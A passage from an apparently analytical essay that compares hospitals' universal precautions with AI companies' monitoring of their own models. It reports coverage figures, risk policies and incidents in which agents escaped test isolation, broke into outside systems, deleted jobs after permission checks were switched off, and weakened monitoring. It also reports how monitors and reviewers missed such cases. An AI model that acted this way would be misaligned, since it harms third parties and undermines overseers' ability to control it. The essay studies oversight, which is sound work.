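The earlier example assumed 40 percent compliance under a blanket rule. If compliance is 60 percent, as in the Canadian hospitals, the blanket rule does better at any sensitivity below 75 percent, rather than below 50 percent. The 80 percent compliance assumed for flagged cases also now looks high.

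A different kind of warning did seem to help. *Barrier precautions in trauma resuscitation* (DiGiacomo, Hoff and colleagues, 1997) reviewed video of 66 resuscitations. Compliance was 91.8 percent when the team knew in advance that a patient was coming and 62.5 percent when it did not. With advance notice, staff knew they would soon need the equipment and had time to put it on.

### What staff report about themselves

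Observation is expensive, so researchers often ask staff how well they comply, but staff tend to overrate themselves. Kim and Lee (2022), in *Difference between self-reported adherence to standard precautions and surveillance*, surveyed 163 nurses at one South Korean hospital. More than a week later, infection-control nurses watched them at work. The nurses had rated themselves about 95 out of 100 on average, but the observers gave them an average of 76.8.

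The gap between nurses' own ratings and their observed scores was small for safe injections, which scored at least 90 by both methods, but 20 points or more for hand hygiene and protective equipment. Observed scores ranged from 16.7 to 100. Their correlation with nurses' own ratings was only 0.28, so a hospital could not have used the survey to find the nurses who needed help.

Part of the gap arises because the two scores were measured differently. Nurses rated how often they took each precaution, from "never" to "always", and Kim and Lee converted the average rating of 4.7 out of 5 to about 95. That score does not mean that nurses claimed to comply on 95 percent of occasions. The observers' score was the share of precautions that the nurse actually took. The observers were also not perfectly consistent with one another. In a trial run, all three agreed on 17 of 20 cases.

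Other studies also found that staff overestimated their compliance, though often by less. In the Minneapolis emergency departments, staff overestimated their use of gloves, masks and gowns but were about right on goggles. Only 103 of the 196 employees returned the survey, and they may have been the more careful ones.

Surveys can also miss an improvement. Kim and Lee cite a study by Eldridge and colleagues in which observed hand hygiene rose from 47 to 80 percent, while the self-reported figure stayed at about 87 percent. An AI company that wants to know whether its engineers read the actions they approve would learn little by asking them.

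No single figure describes compliance today. Kim and Lee collected their data in 2018, three decades after the original rule, and their figure of 76.8 is close to what Kelen and colleagues found at Johns Hopkins in 1989, although the two studies counted different things. A review by Columbia University researchers found few studies of infection control in emergency departments, and some had measured it too differently to compare (Infection Control Today, *Paper Calls for More Infection Control Surveillance, Standardization in the Emergency Department*, 2014). Hand hygiene compliance in the reviewed studies ranged so widely, from 7.7 to 89.7 percent (Infection Control Today, *IC Care Series Emergency Department*), that one hospital's percentage is a poor guide to another's.

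### Whether exposures fell

The best evidence that universal precautions kept blood off staff comes from *Are Universal Precautions Effective in Reducing the Number of Occupational Exposures* (Wong, Stotka and colleagues, 1991). In the study, 277 physicians filled in a daily questionnaire before and after their hospitals introduced the precautions. Their use of gloves or other barriers during accidents rose from 54 to 73 percent. Accidents in which blood or another fluid actually touched them fell from 5.07 to 2.66 per physician per month of patient care.

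The total number of accidents stayed at about 8.5 a month, but more of the physicians' splashes and spills landed on a glove or gown. This is more convincing than a fall in total reports would be, because physicians who had grown tired of the questionnaire would have reported fewer accidents overall. But the study had no comparison group, and Birnbaum objected that filling in a form every day may itself change how people behave.

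A needle can go through a glove, so needle injuries are a separate problem. For the third part of the Canadian study, 11 hospitals supplied complete records of needle injuries among intensive-care nurses for the 90 days before the new system and the 90 days after it. Birnbaum found no statistically significant change, and most of the apparent fall came from one hospital that had started with a very high rate. Injuries fell in four of the six hospitals where recapping was still common, but in only one of the four where it was not, the opposite of what one would expect from the guidelines. There were so few injuries, however, that the study could easily have missed a real effect.

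In *Temporal association between implementation of universal precautions and a sustained, progressive decrease*, Beekmann, Vlahov and colleagues (1994) tracked reported injuries over a longer period, from 1985 to 1991, at the hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Injuries fell significantly when the hospital introduced universal precautions and kept falling in later years. In *Frequency of nonparenteral occupational exposures to blood and body fluids* (1991), workers reported an average of 35.8 skin contacts with blood a year before training in universal precautions and 18.1 after it, but 559 workers answered the first survey and only 269 the second.

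Several other things changed at the NIH hospital in the same years. The hospital introduced the rule in November 1987 along with compulsory training and a written exam, according to PlainTrial, a website that summarises clinical studies. In 1988 a worker caught HIV on the job, which Beekmann and colleagues acknowledge may have affected their results. An infected colleague could frighten staff into taking more care regardless of the rule. Hospitals generally were also installing puncture-resistant disposal boxes and teaching staff not to recap needles. These measures are a less likely explanation, since most studies of them found only limited success, according to Oregon State University's *Sharps Management Plan*.

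Injury records also depend on what staff choose to report. The NIH hospital had begun to offer zidovudine, an HIV drug, after accidents. This gave staff a reason to report them, so if anything it should have raised the count. In the Canadian study, 11 nurses at the hospitals with complete records said they had had a needle injury in the previous month, but the hospitals had records of only four.

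Reporting was far worse among nurses in an anonymous survey by Ramsey and Glenn (1996), *Nurses' Body Fluid Exposure Reporting, HIV Testing, and Hepatitis B Vaccination Rates*. They had reported only 4.1 percent of their exposures to employee health officials. If that share had doubled, official records would have shown twice as many exposures even if the actual number had not changed. By the nurses' own account, contacts with body fluids did not fall between 1991 and 1993, the period in which the OSHA rule took effect, but hepatitis B vaccination rose from 61.4 to 82.5 percent. Vaccination takes only a short course of injections, whereas nurses have to decide to put on gloves many times a day.

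### Safer needles

The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000 pushed hospitals to adopt safer needles. In a 2012 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Phillips, Conaway and Jagger examined records of nearly 24,000 injuries from needles and other sharp instruments at 85 hospitals in ten states between 1995 and 2005, according to HealthDay's *'Needlestick' Law Linked to Drop in Health Worker Injuries*. Injury rates had been rising before the law took effect in 2001, but then fell by about 38 percent and stayed well below the old level through 2005. Over the same period, hospitals switched on a large scale from conventional devices to safer ones.

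New equipment may have reduced injuries where reminders had not. The advice not to recap needles predated universal precautions, and the OSHA rule had been in force since 1992, yet injuries were still rising in the late 1990s. In the Minneapolis emergency departments, staff had recapped about a third of their needles, usually with the more dangerous two-handed method, even though every treatment room had a disposal box.

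Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, in *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings*, compared injuries in surgery with those in other departments at 87 hospitals from 1993 to 2006. The law applied to both, but its requirement for safer devices got little attention in surgery, and injuries rose there after the law passed. If publicity or paperwork had caused the fall in injuries elsewhere, injuries should have fallen in surgery too. The comparison is imperfect because surgeons also use scalpels and suture needles, which are harder to redesign.

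Besides the new devices, the Act gave frontline staff more say in choosing equipment, according to UVA Health's *Federal Law Slashed Needlestick Injuries, New UVA Research Shows*. This could have helped reduce injuries. The Act also required an injury log, but that probably raised the count, so it is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers acknowledged that other factors might have contributed, according to the University of Virginia's *New U.Va. Research Shows Federal Law Slashed Needlestick Injuries*.

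Some of the improvement may also have come before the law. *Safety success sharps injuries are cut in half* reports that nurses at teaching hospitals had about half as many injuries in 2001 as in 1993. If their rate fell by 38 percent in 2001, like the overall rate, it must have fallen by about a fifth before then. The NIH hospital had also reduced its injuries a decade before the Act. Safer devices are still the most likely explanation for most of the sudden drop, but training and rules may already have reduced injuries.

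The design of the device matters too. According to Relias Media's *Needlesticks, sharps injuries dropping but safety device push must continue*, manufacturers moved from simple needle shields to passive devices, which need no extra step from the user. One university hospital in northern Italy phased in passive devices between 2007 and 2016, and *Time Trends of Percutaneous Injuries in Hospital Nurses* tracked injuries there over that period. Day-shift injuries fell by about 21 percent a year throughout. Night-shift injuries fell almost as fast until 2012, then rose by 13.5 percent a year. By 2016 the night-shift nurses had become much younger and less experienced than the day-shift nurses. The study could not prove that this caused the rise, but staffing evidently still mattered even with passive devices.

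Some injuries also seem hard to prevent even with safer equipment. Dulon, Stranzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers*, found that the number of injuries reported each year in Germany hardly changed between 2015 and 2024. About a third of the injuries involved a device with a built-in safety mechanism. This does not show that the mechanisms fail, because the figure depends on how many of the devices in use have one. Another third or so happened after use and were related to disposal.

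A hospital that uses self-sheathing needles for every patient is still applying a blanket rule, but nurses need less effort to follow it. Similarly, engineers need less effort to limit what a model can access than to read every request.

### What observers could not see

People may behave better when they know they are being watched, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Staff in the Minneapolis study signed consent forms and knew it concerned safety, and Henry and colleagues thought this had probably raised compliance. Kelen and colleagues hid the purpose of their study, and Birnbaum's observers worked covertly, but both studies still had an observer present. Kim and Lee note that hand hygiene looks even worse in video studies, where no observer is in the room. Most published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

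Observers also miss what happens when they are absent. Kim and Lee's observers worked only weekday day shifts, and the Italian figures suggest that staff behavior can be quite different at night. The Minneapolis observers stood at a discreet distance and did not check gloves for tears.

None of these studies shows how many infections the precautions prevented. Henry and colleagues put the risk of HIV at about 0.3 percent for each needle injury involving infected blood, or about one infection in every 330 such injuries. Few hospitals could detect a change in something so rare. According to ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, there is also no national data to confirm that the fall in needle injuries led to fewer infections.

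An AI company can avoid some of these problems because its software can record every approval, at any hour, without an observer in the room. But the record shows only that someone clicked "approve", and the company would need another way to find out whether they had read the request.

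## The record of AI companies: written policy, coverage and incidents

An AI company's software can log everything its models do, so the company should know its coverage much better than hospitals knew their glove use. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures, along with their safety policies and accounts of what has gone wrong, but almost all the public information comes from the companies themselves.

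### Which models the policies cover

A company can decide which models need safeguards based on what the models can do, how staff use them, or how they behaved in alignment tests. Only the last conflicts with treating every model as untrusted by default. If a company monitors every model above some level of ability, including those that pass its alignment tests, it doesn't have to tell aligned models from misaligned ones. It still has to choose the right threshold, much as the CDC had to decide which body fluids to cover.

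Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) sets thresholds based on what AI systems can do or how they are used. The misalignment threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage if inclined to. Anthropic commits to describing its models' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular risk reports, but it does not list safeguards that every such system must have.

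Anthropic recommends that every AI developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not commit sabotage with grave and irreversible consequences. The argument can draw on access limits, code review, monitoring, proof that the models are unable to commit such sabotage, and evidence that they are well aligned and so not inclined to. A developer could therefore offer clean alignment test results in place of some of the other safeguards, which a policy of treating every model as untrusted by default would not allow.

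Anthropic plans something closer to a blanket rule for a later stage, when its models can replace its whole research staff or have dramatically sped up AI progress. It would then log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems caused by people or models. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything". In August, thezvi judged that the company was not close to completing its plans for that stage.

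The policy has also become less binding. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one company paused for safety and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July, whereas the CDC kept universal precautions for nine years with one main update. Frequent revision makes it harder to tell whether a company has kept to a rule, though it may suit a fast-moving field.

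The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but called the proposed safeguards against misalignment "quite concerning/inadequate". It also objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

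OpenAI went further in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out a new monitoring rule for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's models, uses tools. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools.

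This rule still applies to a model that passes an alignment test, so it comes close to treating capable models as untrusted by default. OpenAI has also added screening, as hospitals do. It put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses thresholds. A model reaches the misalignment threshold if it can reason well enough about its situation to undermine human control, even if no test has found it inclined to. Google DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of such a model's written reasoning. None of the three companies promises the same minimum precautions for every model it runs.

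### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", for four main reasons. Based on its experience with earlier models and training methods, it thought dangerous goals were unlikely. Its alignment tests had found no such goals that the model pursued consistently. It also thought the model was unable to undermine those tests, and had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to complete long tasks alone. Monitoring and security were additional safeguards, so the case rested mainly on evidence that the model was well aligned or not capable enough to hide misalignment.

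According to the same report, sabotage on this scale would be very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything that AI did. It would be highly plausible if AI routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. Anthropic has since moved towards the second situation. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* said that the company now routinely granted enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. By August its staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An AI model also reviewed code changes, which thezvi took to mean that people no longer did most of the reviewing.

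Anthropic's August risk report has a more formal argument, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the chance that it exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then argues that most of these factors are low. The argument depends most on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that is right, a lack of warning signs is reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if it is wrong. Hospitals that isolated only known carriers made a similar assumption.

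The August report raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later explained that it made the change because it was less certain after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the main cause was a UK government test of Claude Mythos 5, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet seen. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

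thezvi called "very low" misleading at best and would have leaned towards "medium". Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these labels, so the change shows that the company became less confident but not by how much. It also shows a weakness in resting the case on evidence of good alignment. A few bad incidents can undermine that evidence within weeks, while the company goes on using the models.

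### How much the companies monitor

In February Anthropic reported that an automated system reviewed at least 10 percent of the prompts that most internal users sent to Claude Code, its coding tool. Some kinds of use had no such review. By mid-July the company had two monitors, both of them Claude models, and it sampled different kinds of activity at very different rates:

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
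|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions that could have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

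These rates apply to most internal users, and Anthropic excludes some non-coding uses. About half of all the text from common agent software reached the second monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is. The figures are not directly comparable with the 10 percent from February, which counted prompts to a single tool.

Sampling matters a good deal if the monitor is imperfect. In the earlier example, a monitor that caught 40 percent of harmful acts, each independently, had a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of five. If it read only a random quarter of the activity, the chance would fall to 41 percent. Anthropic has better coverage than this for its most common coding agents, where the other monitor reads all output with written reasoning.

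A person then has to review what the monitors find. Anthropic uses a second automated stage to remove false alarms, and its researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. According to thezvi, this stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. A company could raise its coverage to 100 percent and still learn little more if the same few people had to read the results.

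People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this happened when the company checked its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat, and Anthropic has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to misalignment. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and restored each flagged environment only after fixing it. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The automated check had covered these environments, so this was a failure of compliance.

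By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use. It was also building controls, comparable to sharps containers, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI reported a much higher figure in March 2026, when it said that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, to monitor 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The remainder came mainly from custom or local set-ups, according to IT Brief UK. In one case an agent tried to get around a restriction, and OpenAI found that instructions it had written had encouraged this. Rewording them made such incidents rarer but did not end them. The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, but this is an easy test because employees probably notice the most obvious problems.

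The 99.9 percent figure covered only coding traffic. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated on internal coding agents and its main training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its new rule is broader, but OpenAI has not given a company-wide figure for the percentage monitored. It estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

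OpenAI has also set a default response to the most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Similarly, CDC's 1996 guideline has hospital staff isolate a patient with suspicious symptoms before the laboratory confirms the diagnosis. OpenAI has not published how often its teams meet the deadline, a figure that would be comparable to a hospital's count of glove use.

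### METR's assessment of four companies

The main outside check on internal use is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this information with its own tests and published work. It assessed each company as a whole, independently of any product release, which suits a risk that begins before release.

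METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR did not say that any agent had started a rogue deployment.

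According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. thezvi found this comforting at first, but no longer did after thinking about it further.

METR disclosed that a company could withdraw from the exercise at any point before approving the release of its non-public information, and that METR would then not reveal that the company had taken part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. By contrast, Birnbaum reported that half of the hospitals enrolled in the glove study dropped out, so readers could take this into account.

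Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies it assesses. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, as they often had with METR's earlier evaluations. These conditions probably make the report somewhat too favourable, so its warning about small rogue deployments deserves more weight than its lack of worse findings.

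### What went wrong

Like a doctor's published case report on a single patient, an incident at an AI company can reveal a new danger but not how common it is. For each incident, it helps to ask whether the company had no precaution, had one but did not apply it, or applied one that failed.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's disclosure described models escaping a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI had therefore used isolation as a precaution, but it was insufficient.

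OpenAI was testing the models without the extra safeguards it puts on its public products, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and its monitoring did not yet cover all runs with tools. Afterwards OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, and let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

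OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that Claude models had got into real organisations' systems in six of them, across three separate incidents. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for further cases.

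The models did not have to break out of their test environments to reach the internet. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the environments online. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the environment, and that layer was missing. It had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its report on the incidents that its normal guardrails would have blocked the behaviour. That is plausible but hard to check, and the automatic filter that Anthropic later tested would have missed most of one model's actions.

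Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and did so afterward. The six runs were about one in 23,500, so a thorough review of a random 1 percent of the runs would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. thezvi points out that Anthropic's case for low risk assumes it would notice if its models misbehaved, yet it noticed these incidents only after a competitor had disclosed one.

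The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a different kind of incident in its own tests, where it deliberately gave models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. It ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in ten of the runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to ai.rud.is. The incident shows what the models may do without these precautions, but little about how well the precautions work.

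Evaluators need to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, and a strict blanket rule would prevent this. The OSHA standard handles exceptions by requiring an investigation whenever a worker goes without protection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to make up for missing safeguards with stronger ones elsewhere. It asks them to seal the test environment, verify that it is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor the run as it happens. It also asks them to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of only saying that it has no access. In Anthropic's incidents, being told they had no internet access may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

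In another incident at Anthropic, during ordinary work, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the damage led to the agents' discovery. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company had both monitoring and permission checks, but neither was in use here. It has since added controls that would very likely have kept the checks on.

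A longer gap concerned misuse by people, not misalignment. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors who gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the August report. About 50,000 people were involved. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing alerted Anthropic to the gap. When it later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. The episode still shows that a company can believe for eleven months that a precaution is universal when it is not, because a missing filter is harder to notice than a nurse's missing gloves.

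A more encouraging case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The original tests were an insufficient precaution, but limiting the model's use gave the company a second chance to find the problem. The pause also shows that a company will sometimes withdraw a model its staff are already using, despite the lost work.

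According to thezvi, Anthropic now holds a formal review before deploying a model internally, and it first used Model 2 only in places with better controls. The review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and most of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model.

Limited use and new rules did not end the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI agents weakened monitoring during routine coding work.

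In most of these cases, the company already had a relevant precaution but was not using it where things went wrong. That supports a blanket rule, since the companies were poor at predicting where they would need their safeguards. It also suggests the rule would be hard to carry out, because the gaps were in old instructions, contractors' accounts and partners' systems that nobody had thought to check. However, the cases are a biased sample, because there is usually no incident to report when a safeguard works, and a company with poor monitoring may not notice the incidents it has.

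### What the law requires

OSHA made universal precautions a legal requirement about four years after CDC first recommended them. Laws on frontier AI have so far mostly let companies choose their own precautions and required them to describe what they chose.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes furthest on internal deployment. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

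Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can also count if it materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Since 2001, OSHA has required hospitals to log every injury from a contaminated needle, whether or not the worker becomes infected.

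New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models mainly concern models that a company places on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it is less clear how the law applies to a model that a company keeps entirely to itself, such as Model 2. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary under that code, and OpenAI (2026) says that the document also covers the California law.

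None of these laws sets a minimum share of internal activity that a company must monitor, so a company that monitored 10 percent and said so accurately could comply. The laws make it riskier to quietly abandon a published promise, at least in California, where a developer must follow its own framework. But the developer can change the framework, as Anthropic has often done with its voluntary policy.

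### What the companies' own figures can show

Coverage figures from AI companies come from computer records rather than memory, so they should be more reliable than the nurses' self-ratings in Kim and Lee's study. But outsiders can seldom check them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises outside review of a risk report only in special cases, such as when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, thezvi notes.

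The companies' admissions of failure are more persuasive than the percentages they report, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. But the admissions are a poor basis for comparing companies, because one that disclosed nothing would look safer than Anthropic and OpenAI, which have disclosed more than the law seems to require. Hospitals had the same problem with needle injuries, because a safer hospital could look worse if it reported them more fully.

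The percentages also depend on what the company counts. OpenAI could truthfully report 99.9 percent coverage of its coding traffic, but that figure did not include evaluations, and four months later agents in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face. In the Canadian study, Birnbaum chose the twelve tasks on which observers judged the nurses, whereas AI companies still choose which of their own activities to count.

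## Staff surveys: why people skip precautions and what culture changes

Researchers have asked hospital staff why they sometimes go without gloves, because observers can count how often this happens but can't see the reasons. The answers suggest what might happen at an AI company that told its engineers to treat every model as possibly misaligned.

### Reasons for skipping precautions

*Variables influencing worker compliance with universal precautions in the emergency department* (Williams, Campbell and colleagues, 1994) reports an anonymous survey of the 95 emergency staff at a suburban trauma centre in the American Midwest, of whom 53 replied. The questionnaire listed ten possible reasons for skipping precautions and asked staff to tick any that applied. The most common was lack of time, at 74 percent. The next, at 57 percent, was being less careful when a patient seemed to be at lower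 risk of HIV or hepatitis B. Staff also said that equipment was not immediately available (41 percent) and that they had forgotten (34 percent). Only 9 percent said they did not know when to take precautions, so ignorance was not the main problem.

Of the reasons staff give for skipping precautions, the belief that a patient is low-risk matters most. A nurse who is short of time skips gloves for infected and uninfected patients alike, and the hospital can help by putting gloves at every bedside. But a nurse who skips them because a patient seems low-risk is screening patients by her own impression, which is the guesswork CDC introduced universal precautions to end. If staff sort patients privately, managers may think a blanket rule is in force when staff are actually screening, and nobody has measured how many infected patients they miss.

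If staff privately screen patients and guess better than chance who is infected, they will wear gloves for infected patients more often than if they skipped gloves equally often at random. But screening also gives them a reason to wear gloves less often overall, and it fails with infected patients who look well, the ones CDC wrote the rule for.

Emergency staff have to work fast on badly injured patients, and many find that protective equipment gets in the way. Williams and colleagues suggest that staff who feel they cannot both do the job and protect themselves may resolve the conflict by deciding that the risk is small.

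The 57 percent is a share of staff, not of occasions, so it does not show how much less careful they were. *Health Care Workers and Standard Precautions* (Punia, Nair and Shetty, 2014) gives some idea, based on a survey of 162 nurses and doctors in the emergency unit of a hospital in south India. For a task with a high risk of splashes, 22 percent said they wore eye protection when they did not know the patient's HIV status, compared with 59 percent when they knew the patient was positive. For gowns, the figures were 28 and 59 percent.

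With these figures for eye protection, the blanket rule would protect more risky contacts than a targeted rule would, but only if the test caught fewer than about 38 percent of infections. A blanket rule loses much of its advantage when staff apply it this selectively. But staff may overstate the care they take with known carriers. Williams and colleagues cite a study of surgery at San Francisco General Hospital in which knowing a patient's infection status made no difference to how often staff were exposed to blood.

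### Exposures that staff did not report

Staff in the Williams survey estimated a total of 475 significant exposures, such as needle injuries or blood on broken skin, during their careers in emergency departments. They had reported only 47 of these, about 10 percent, to the employee health service. The total excludes one person with more than 20 years in the field who alone estimated 500 exposures, which shows how rough these recollections are.

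Some staff may have seen little point in reporting. Nearly a third of respondents did not know the procedure after exposure to HIV-infected blood, and only 8 of 49 thought they could take zidovudine, the HIV drug the NIH hospital offered after accidents. Williams and colleagues also cite research in which staff worried about confidentiality or found the reporting system hard to reach.

Reporting also depends on the kind of exposure. In 1997 Gershon, Karkashian and colleagues surveyed 789 workers at a large urban hospital about the previous six months (*Hospital safety climate and its relationship with safe work practices*). The workers said they had reported 71 percent of needle injuries, 51 percent of splashes to the eyes or mouth, 33 percent of cuts and 21 percent of contacts with open wounds. They seem to have decided for themselves which exposures to report, much as the emergency staff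 decided which patients to wear gloves for.

In the Indian survey, 28 of the 162 staff had had a needle injury in the past year. Punia and colleagues say that 5.6 percent reported it. This seems to be a percentage of all 162 staff, because 5.6 percent of 28 is not a whole number of people. If so, 9 of the 28 injured staff, or about a third, reported their injury.

AI companies also rely on staff reports. OpenAI, for example, compared its monitor's alerts with the problems employees had reported. If employees report only a tenth of the odd behaviour they see, this comparison leaves out most of it. No AI company seems to have published an estimate of how much of this behaviour its employees report.

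### Safety climate

Some hospitals did much better than others, and researchers wanted to know whether culture was the reason. In a study published in 1995, Robyn Gershon and colleagues surveyed 3,000 workers at three US hospitals and got 1,716 usable replies. Relias Media's *Better training can boost HCW compliance with UP* reports that only 23.7 percent of the workers complied. The standard was demanding, because workers had to take each of 11 precautions "always" or "often". Someone with an independent 88 percent chance of doing so for each precaution would meet the full standard only about a quarter of the time.

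Compliance was higher among staff who gave certain answers:

| Staff who | Complied | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the hospital was strongly committed to safety | 26% | 9% |
| Saw little conflict between protecting themselves and caring for patients | 25% | 10% |
| Believed the precautions would lower their risk | 24% | 10% |
| Scored low on a scale of risk-taking | 25% | 16% |
| Worked fewer than 50 hours a week | 25% | 17% |
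| Reported little stress at work | 26% | 19% |

Most staff knew the precautions very well, but those who knew them better did not comply more. Physicians complied less than nurses (16.2 versus 26.5 percent). Gershon told Relias Media that physicians got less training and did not like nurses telling them what to do.

The widest gap in the table is for safety climate, employees' shared perceptions of how safe their workplace is and how seriously their employer takes safety. Gershon and colleagues examined it more closely in the 1997 survey, where they counted staff as complying if they scored at least 80 percent on a list of 14 precautions. The odds of complying were 3.3 times as high among staff who called their workplace clean and orderly, and 2.3 times as high among those who thought senior managers supported safety. The ratio between the percentages of staff who complied is smaller than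 the odds ratio. For example, if 30 percent of staff in untidy areas complied, an odds ratio of 3.3 would imply that 59 percent did in tidy ones, about twice the share.

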